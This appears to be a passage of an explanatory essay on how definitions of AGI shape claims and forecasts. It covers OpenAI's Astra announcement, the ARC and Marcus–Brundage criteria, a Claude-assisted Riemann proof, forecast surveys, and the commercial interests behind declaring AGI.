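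The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the argument, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If AGI must be a single system, the proof is not evidence that Astra qualifies. It would be stronger evidence of a patchwork AGI.

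Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, judged Huang's announcement by a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. They would regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which almost no adult could write, but not for laughing at a film.

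Other sceptics make criticisms that are compatible with very high performance. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet before it could reason. This is an objection to how AI learns. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, said that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, although it works faster. His criticism compares Astra with an expert in the subject, and many people could not do what he asks it to do.

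The economist Basil Halperin gave Roytburg a more ordinary example. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra is newer and may do better, but the test is useful because nearly anyone could do the task alone.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize builds its tests to find the tasks of this kind that remain, and replaces each test once AI has nearly solved it.

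Like a definition that requires every ability, the criterion dates AGI by whatever AI learns to do last, in this case the last easy task. If a machine could prove new theorems in year 2 but could not load an unfamiliar dishwasher until year 12, AGI would arrive no earlier than year 12. By then the machine would probably be far better at proving theorems than any person.

AGI comes late by this criterion because AI, unlike a child, has not mastered everyday tasks before difficult ones. A machine that developed in a child's order could meet the criterion while still useless at research mathematics, so the criterion itself does not make AGI late.

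Events in November 2026 illustrate how far apart the two kinds of task can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Lean specialists certified the formal version, which runs to about 17 million lines, by computer within a day, but in early December no human fully understood it.

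Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to doing what an untrained eight-year-old can. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), other users answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of prior training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

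Proving one theorem, however famous, doesn't establish superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires AI to exceed people in virtually all domains. LeCun's robots show that some tasks are still easy for people and hard for AI, but this matters only if AGI includes physical tasks. If AGI requires only what people can do at a computer, the remaining examples are less dramatic, such as moving playlists without supervision.

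It is also easier to show that AI fails this criterion than to show that it meets it. One easy task that AI can't do shows that AGI hasn't arrived, but if nobody finds such a task, that may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place, as with KataGo's weakness. Researchers also don't reliably predict which tasks will stay hard, as ARC Prize found when Astra surpassed people in action efficiency.

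### How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasts of AGI range from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about a "weakly general" system that must pass several tests, including a Turing test and an old Atari game. The full version of the question adds a two-hour Turing test with expert questioning and the assembly of a model car. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asking some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

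| Forecast | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak version (July 2026) | Pass a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, full version (July 2026) | Pass harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | Beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
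| AI Impacts, tasks (2023) | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (2023) | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The third forecast is later than it looks because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% and reaches 50% some years later.

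The effect of the definition is clearest in answers from the same group. On Metaculus, the harder definition adds about four years to the forecast. Many of the same people probably answer both questions, so most of this difference must come from what the questions require.

In the AI Impacts survey, the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. This gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations remember parts of the work that they overlook when they think about tasks, or imagine customers who insist on a human. Such a large effect from wording alone is a good reason not to take either date very seriously, especially since the survey is three years old.

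Different definitions explain only part of the 18-year gap between the forecasts from Metaculus (2032) and the Forecasting Research Institute (2050). The Institute's definition requires no robot, so in that respect it is easier to meet than the full Metaculus version, but it covers every office profession and compares AI with some of the best people in each. The forecasters also differ, and the Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The two surveys can't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

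All these forecasts predate Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those results might bring the dates forward, but much less for definitions of human-level AI that require robots or the ability to do every occupation than for definitions based on solving difficult problems.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, argue that AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which obviously worked when it was first exploded and soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important. A system's effects depend on how businesses, governments and users adapt, so those effects don't change suddenly at any particular level of ability.

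This also explains why AGI has so many definitions. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on the world, but they have to define it by what the system can do, and the two are only loosely connected. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI is not a reason to act.

Financial markets offer some support. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth, real interest rates would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Roytburg cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Investors evidently don't expect a release to set off explosive economic growth, though they could be wrong. Real rates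 have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that rise to spending by companies building data centres.

Some narrower thresholds do matter. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing this threshold gave people a reason to act at once, and because it concerned only one ability, nobody had to decide whether Astra was AGI.

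Automated research could be a more important threshold, because of the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose each improvement in training algorithms leads to another that is 99% as large. Starting from 1%, the first ten improvements add up to about 9.6%, and the total never exceeds 100%, however many follow. If each improvement is instead 101% as large as the last, the first ten add up to about 10.5%, but the total grows without limit. The early difference between 9.6% and 10.5% would be easy to miss at the time.

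Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that no single day will mark the change, but a threshold can be important even if no one notices when AI crosses it. This threshold would depend on AI's ability to do research, and AI might cross it before or after meeting a given definition of AGI. Their argument is strong against AGI as a general label but weaker against thresholds in particular abilities.

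### Who gains by declaring it?

People who declare that AGI has arrived often have something to sell. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang promised another 400,000 of them. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. When US markets reopened, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, but Nvidia's fell 2%.

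OpenAI can also benefit from claiming to have built AGI, since the claim may help it attract customers, investors and staff. The declaration no longer affects Microsoft's rights, so it carries less legal risk for OpenAI than a formal declaration might once have carried. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the Riemann proof, because it went public that same week, but outsiders could check the result for themselves.

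Such checks are harder when a company reports its own scores. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. For example, Astra's reported rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some changes favoured competitors, and OpenAI said that scores normally vary by a few points between test runs.

Critics have interests as well. Marcus is known for his scepticism and has a bet that uses the ten tasks, so a demanding list suits him. Forrester accuses independent critics like him of moving the goalposts, but that charge does not apply to the ten tasks, which Marcus and Brundage published well before Astra existed.
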